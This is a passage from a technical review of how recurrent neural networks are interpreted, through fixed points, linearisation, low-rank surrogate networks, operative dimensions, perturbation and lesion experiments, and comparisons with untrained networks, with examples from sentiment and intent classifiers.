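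A small one-step error can make a model look more accurate than it is. If each word moved the state by 10% of the state's length, a model that predicted no movement at all would also have an error of 10%. Errors also last longest in the directions that store information. Suppose every word adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. Where the multiplier is 0.5, the total never exceeds 0.02. Along a line attractor, where the multiplier is 1, the total reaches 1.75 after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. Even if the errors have random signs, they typically add up to 0.13.

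Smith and colleagues avoided this accumulation by training the linear model and the network together. They penalised differences between the two models' hidden states, as well as motion at the chosen expansion points. The resulting switching model could run through whole 25-step trials without being given the true state. Its error was still much lower than that of ordinary linearisation, which had to receive the true state at every step.

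However, the joint training changed the fixed points it was meant to explain. An ordinary gated network trained on the 3-bit flip-flop had stable fixed points at the corners and saddles between them, whereas the jointly trained network had marginally stable points in both places. Smith and colleagues found the same change when they started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network. In a second task, which required the network to integrate one of two signals, the fixed points hardly changed. The switching model therefore shows that a network can solve the flip-flop by moving between nearly linear regimes, but not that an ordinary network does so.

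### Replacing the weights with simpler ones

Another kind of stand-in keeps the nonlinear units but simplifies the connections. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) recorded the activity of a trained network, then trained a second network with a low-rank recurrent matrix to reproduce the activity of every unit. The task was context-dependent, with a cue indicating which of two noisy signals the network should report. A rank-one stand-in reproduced the activity accurately. It also performed the task when connected to the original readout, although it had never been trained on the output. Rank two was enough for a task that required comparing two stimuli separated by a delay.

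Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, kept the original weights and looked for parts they could delete. Removing a direction $a$ (a vector of length 1) from the output side of the weight matrix gives

$$\hat W = W - a\,(a^{T}W) .$$

At a state with unit activities $r$, this changes the next state by $(\delta t/\tau)\,|a \cdot Wr|$. The change is largest when $a$ points along the recurrent input $Wr$ and zero when $a$ is perpendicular to it. Each sampled state therefore contributes one direction, and combining these directions amounts to a principal component analysis of the recurrent input without subtracting the mean. The leading components are the *operative dimensions*.

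The two studies trained different networks on similar context-dependent tasks, and the rank they needed depended heavily on the method:

| Simplification | Network from | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fit new low-rank weights to the activity | Valente and colleagues | 1 |
| Keep the largest singular values of the weights | Valente and colleagues | 4 or 5 |
| Keep the operative dimensions of the weights | Krause and colleagues | 15 |
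| Keep the largest singular values of the weights | Krause and colleagues | 88 |

For a sine-wave generator, Krause and colleagues needed 29 operative dimensions to keep the reduced network's error to at most four times that of the full network. When they used the directions with the largest singular values instead, they needed 86. The numbers for singular values are probably large because each network started with random weights, and training leaves most of them in place.

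In one network, the 60 largest singular directions were enough for the network to choose correctly on two kinds of trial. Adding the 61st made it give the same answer on both. The extra direction changed the flow only slightly, but it did so near the start of the trial, where a small deflection decided the outcome. A direction can therefore change the output a lot without contributing much to the dynamics overall.

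The derivation also shows why operative dimensions work only near the states used to compute them. When Krause and colleagues computed them from random states instead of states from the task, the reduced networks performed much worse.

A network fitted to reproduce another network's activity can do so accurately without recovering its weights. Valente and colleagues tested this by fitting networks to low-rank networks whose weights they knew. The fitted networks reproduced 91–98% of the variance in activity, but the correlation between true and recovered weights was only 0.39 to 0.57. After they removed the parts of the weights that theory predicts are irrelevant, the correlation rose to at least 0.93 on three tasks and to 0.63 on the fourth.

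The two-unit networks from the previous section are an extreme case. The rank-one network B matches network A perfectly during the task, and the two diverge only when one unit is pushed.

### Pushing the state and silencing units

An intervention is most informative when the proposed mechanism predicts its effect in advance. Small pushes test the Jacobian. In the discrete unit with a weight of 2, the multiplier at the attractor near 0.96 is 0.17, so a push of −0.1 should shrink to −0.017 after one step, and the actual value is −0.020. Larger pushes test the boundary of the basin. For a push of −1, linearisation also predicts a return to 0.96, but the state lands just below zero and goes to −0.96.

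Random pushes are a weak comparison for a push along a chosen axis. In 50 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only 0.14 with any given axis, so a random push moves the state about 14% as far along that axis as a push of the same length along the axis itself. Random pushes should therefore have a weaker effect than pushes along almost any direction that influences the output. A stricter comparison uses other directions with the same variance, or with the same immediate effect on the readout. Very large pushes are also a problem because they may carry the state into regions it never visits during the task.

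Valente and colleagues used their rank-one model to predict the effect of silencing units. Grouping the model's units by their connection weights revealed two populations with strong input from the context cues. The cues moved these units to flatter or steeper parts of the tanh, which changed how strongly they responded to the signals. Silencing one population impaired the model in only one context, and silencing the second impaired it only in the other. Each unit in the model corresponds to one in the original network, so they silenced the same units there and found the same selective impairments. The populations were not apparent in the original network's weights.

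This is much stronger evidence than the accurate imitation alone, because the model predicted which context would fail, whereas general damage would probably have impaired both. Valente and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to recordings from a monkey, and they could silence 570 of the model's 727 units with little effect on its performance. But it is only a prediction that the monkey's brain would respond the same way, and it can't be tested with existing recordings.

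### Changing the weights

A proposed mechanism can also predict how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights. If the weights change slightly, by $\Delta W$, the fixed point $h^* = \tanh(Wh^*)$ shifts by approximately

$$\Delta h^* = (I - DW)^{-1} D\,\Delta W\,h^* ,$$

where $D$ again holds the slopes of the tanh. Along an eigenvector with multiplier $\mu$, the inverse enlarges the shift by a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$. This is 1.2 for a multiplier of 0.17 and 100 for a multiplier of 0.99. Weight noise should therefore disturb a continuous memory far more than a flip-flop's, and the error should appear as drift along the stored quantity.

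Sussillo and Barak's noise test on the moving-average network fits this prediction, because the main problem was drift in the output. They tested 50 noisy copies of the network at each noise level, with 1,000 trials per copy.

A cruder test is to remove connections. Jarne and Laje took ten trained AND networks of 50 units and set their recurrent weights to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value. They then measured the distance between output and target for all four input combinations. This distance passed 1 when they removed 14% of the connections, a sign that the output was deteriorating. At 20% it exceeded 1.5, and the networks no longer worked. Removing only positive or only negative connections also disrupted them.

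These networks are surprisingly fragile. If the 2,500 weights are roughly normally distributed, the smallest 14% account for only about 0.15% of the total squared weight. Adding random noise of the same total size to all the weights would show whether the small connections are especially important or the networks are sensitive to any change.

Showing that a connection is necessary for a behaviour doesn't locate the mechanism. In a chain of 20 units that delays a pulse by 19 steps, cutting any one of the 19 links abolishes the delayed output, but the whole chain produces the delay.

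In an AND network, the output can also fail for several reasons. An attractor may have disappeared, or a pulse may now lead to the wrong basin. A third possibility is that the attractors are still there but their activities no longer cancel in the readout. The output distance is the same measure in all three cases. Two further steps would help to distinguish them:

- Repeating the fixed-point search after each round of removal would show whether an attractor disappears when the output fails.
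- Refitting only the output weights would show whether the hidden states still contain the answer. If this restores the output, the damage was to the readout's balance and the memory itself survived.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Some structure is present before training. In the networks of Krause and colleagues, fewer than ten principal components explained more than 95% of the variance both before and after training, so low-dimensional activity in those networks is not a sign of learning. In the sentiment classifiers, however, activity on the same reviews was much higher-dimensional before training than after.

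Hannagan applied this control to the Continuous Thought Machine, the large image classifier from the opening section. It processes each image in 50 internal steps, or "ticks", and at each tick it selects where in the image to look. It computes its answer from a running record of which pairs of neurons have been active together. With this record frozen, repeated updates converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 tests, and every eigenvalue at those points had a modulus below 1. Another 3,456 runs from different starting states all reached the same fixed points.

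An untrained network also has this apparently learned attractor. The untrained network's largest eigenvalue modulus was typically 0.05, compared with 0.15 after training. Hannagan also tested a network with trained image processing but untrained recurrent connections, so that it received the same image features as the trained network. Its typical value was 0.24. Training therefore seems to weaken the attraction in the first comparison and strengthen it in the second. The second comparison is fairer because the inputs match, but in both cases the attraction comes from the architecture.

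What training clearly added was non-normality. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 3.2 \\ 0 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

illustrates the effect. Both eigenvalues are 0.15, so every disturbance eventually dies away. But a push of length 1 along the second axis first grows to 3.2, then shrinks to 0.96 and 0.22. In the trained classifier, the most sensitive direction typically grew 3.2-fold in one step. In the untrained recurrence, no direction grew at all.

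A difference between trained and untrained networks doesn't show what the learned structure does. The classifier's activity travels across its neurons as a wave. Non-normality could explain this, because it can act like a hidden chain that passes activity from one group of neurons to the next. If so, neurons further along the chain should peak later, but Hannagan found almost no relationship between a neuron's position in the chain and when it peaked (a rank correlation of −0.08). The wave instead followed the fixed point, which moves at every tick as the memory changes. What the learned amplification contributes to classification is still unknown.

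Structure that exists before training can nevertheless be essential afterwards. A trained network may depend on attraction that its architecture provides, so an untrained control shows where a property came from but can't show whether the network uses it. Hannagan's interventions address that second question for other parts of the classifier:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Use another image's choices of where to look | 68% |
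| Keep looking where the first tick's choice points | 48% |
| Hold the neurons' state fixed after tick 4 | 28% |

The first three figures come from 1,000 images and the last from 512, on which the intact network scored 73%. The sequence of places the network looks at matters, but it is largely the same for every image. When the state was frozen, the network became more certain of its answers than usual, although most of them were now wrong. Growing certainty over the ticks is therefore not evidence that the network is getting closer to the right answer.

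### Running the network beyond its training

Testing a network under conditions it wasn't trained on can also distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour on every training trial. Earlier examples include running the network past the end of the trial and sending a second set of pulses to an AND gate. A proposed mechanism should predict both whether performance changes under such conditions and how.

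In the sentiment networks, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. If an opinion at the start of a review is stored along the slowest direction, 61% of its effect should remain after 500 neutral words, compared with less than 1% if it is stored along the other two. Padding reviews with neutral text would test this, although neutral words are not quite the same as no input.

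A wrong prediction outside the training range shows that the explanation has a limited range, but it doesn't necessarily refute the mechanism within the training range. The network's state may have entered a region that training didn't constrain, where the dynamics differ.

### From pulses to text

The 2019 sentiment study was an early attempt to apply fixed-point analysis beyond artificial tasks. It covered four architectures and three collections of film and business reviews. Nearly all the networks had an approximate line attractor aligned with the readout. Positive words moved the state one way along the line, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect, so the networks mostly counted positive and negative words.

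A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5% on the IMDB film reviews, slightly better than any of the recurrent networks, so counting words could explain the networks' performance there. On the Yelp reviews, the simple classifier scored 93.4% and the best recurrent network 95.8%, so the network made over a third fewer errors. The line attractor doesn't explain this advantage. The study suggested that the networks also detect negations such as "not bad", but did not find how.

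The line attractor does not carry over unchanged to other kinds of text. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks to recognise what a user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. Earlier work on text classification suggested that, for seven balanced categories, the states should occupy six dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories. But in networks with 20 recurrent units, four or five components accounted for 95% of the variance.

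The network needs six dimensions only if it keeps all the relative evidence for seven categories. Two can be enough to choose one category, because if seven readout vectors point in equally spaced directions around a circle, a state in any of those directions gives the corresponding category the highest score. This makes the lower figure less surprising.

The final states formed a cluster for each category, in outer regions aligned with the readout vectors. But the number and type of fixed points varied with the size of the network and the kind of recurrent unit. If networks form similar clusters with different fixed points, some of those points may be incidental. The sentences are short, so the state may never approach a fixed point before the network produces its output. In a second dataset, where one category accounted for 74% of the sentences, the clusters for rare categories were less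 distinct, so the geometry of the states reflects the training data as well as the task.

### When every step brings a new input

All these searches hold the input constant, but a text classifier receives a new word at every step. Each word defines a different map with its own fixed points, and the network applies that map only once.

The sentiment study searched for fixed points with the input set to zero. Using the average of all word vectors gave the same results, but this is a weak check because that average was very close to zero. In other tasks, such as the one in the navigation study, the average input can be one that the network never receives.

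How much the assumption costs depends on how quickly the network settles. Suppose the fixed point moves by a distance $v$ at every step, always in the same direction, and each update shrinks the state's distance from the current fixed point by a factor $\mu$. The state then ends up trailing the fixed point by

$$\frac{v}{1 - \mu} .$$

In Hannagan's classifier, the fixed point typically moved by 37 units per tick, and each update reduced the state's distance from it to about 11% of what it had been. The formula gives a lag of 41.6 units, and the measured average was 41.4. The close agreement is partly luck, because the fixed point doesn't move in a straight line. Still, the state was on average only 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point, so the frozen analysis remains informative about where the state goes.

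With a multiplier of 0.99, the state would trail the moving fixed point by the distance that point moves in 100 steps. Directions that store information have multipliers like this, so a network that integrates a changing input may never be near the fixed points for its current input. Its state then depends mostly on how past inputs have added up.

Stable fixed points for each separate input also don't guarantee stability when the input changes. Repeatedly applying the matrix $A$ above brings every state back to zero, and so does repeatedly applying its transpose. If the two alternate, disturbances grow about tenfold every two steps, because each matrix amplifies the direction that the other has just enlarged. This growth can't occur if no map stretches any direction, as in the untrained recurrence. In the trained classifier, the state stayed close to the moving fixed point, so the amplification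 evidently did not build up this way.

Researchers can instead linearise around the path the network follows and multiply the Jacobians from successive steps. The product shows whether a small disturbance grows or dies away under that sequence of inputs. The result applies only to that sequence, so they have to repeat the calculation for many sequences.

Game-playing networks are also harder to test because their actions affect their next input. The February 2026 study of recurrent policies describes their activity as limit cycles, but these cycles may arise from the interaction between the network and the game. Replaying recorded inputs while ignoring the network's actions would remove this feedback. If the hidden state then returns to the same cycle from different starting states, the recorded inputs are enough to produce it. To test whether the agent needs the cycle, researchers would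 have to push the hidden state off it during play and check whether the agent plays worse before the state returns.
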